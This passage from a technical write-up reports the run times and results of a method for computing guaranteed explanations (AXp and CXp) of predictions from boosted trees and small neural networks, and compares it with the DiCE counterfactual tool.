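Every run finished within the five-minute limit. Computing the guarantee takes about as long as finding an ordinary AXp and a CXp separately, but the guarantee is much narrower for the neural networks. For 21.8% of their predictions, no feature was free, so the explanation covered only the witness. Choosing a witness further from the boundary reduced this to 11.8% and added about four milliseconds per prediction.

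Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their method with DiCE, a popular tool that suggests a single changed input. For the boosted trees, DiCE took 0.48 seconds and changed 2.3 features on average, compared with 2.0 features for their method. An AXp can turn DiCE's suggestion into a guarantee too, but in 22.6% of cases the AXp left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed. This can happen only when the suggested change is not minimal, because an AXp of a CXp's witness always contains the whole CXp.

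The neural networks had only 24 hidden units each, so these times say little about larger ones.
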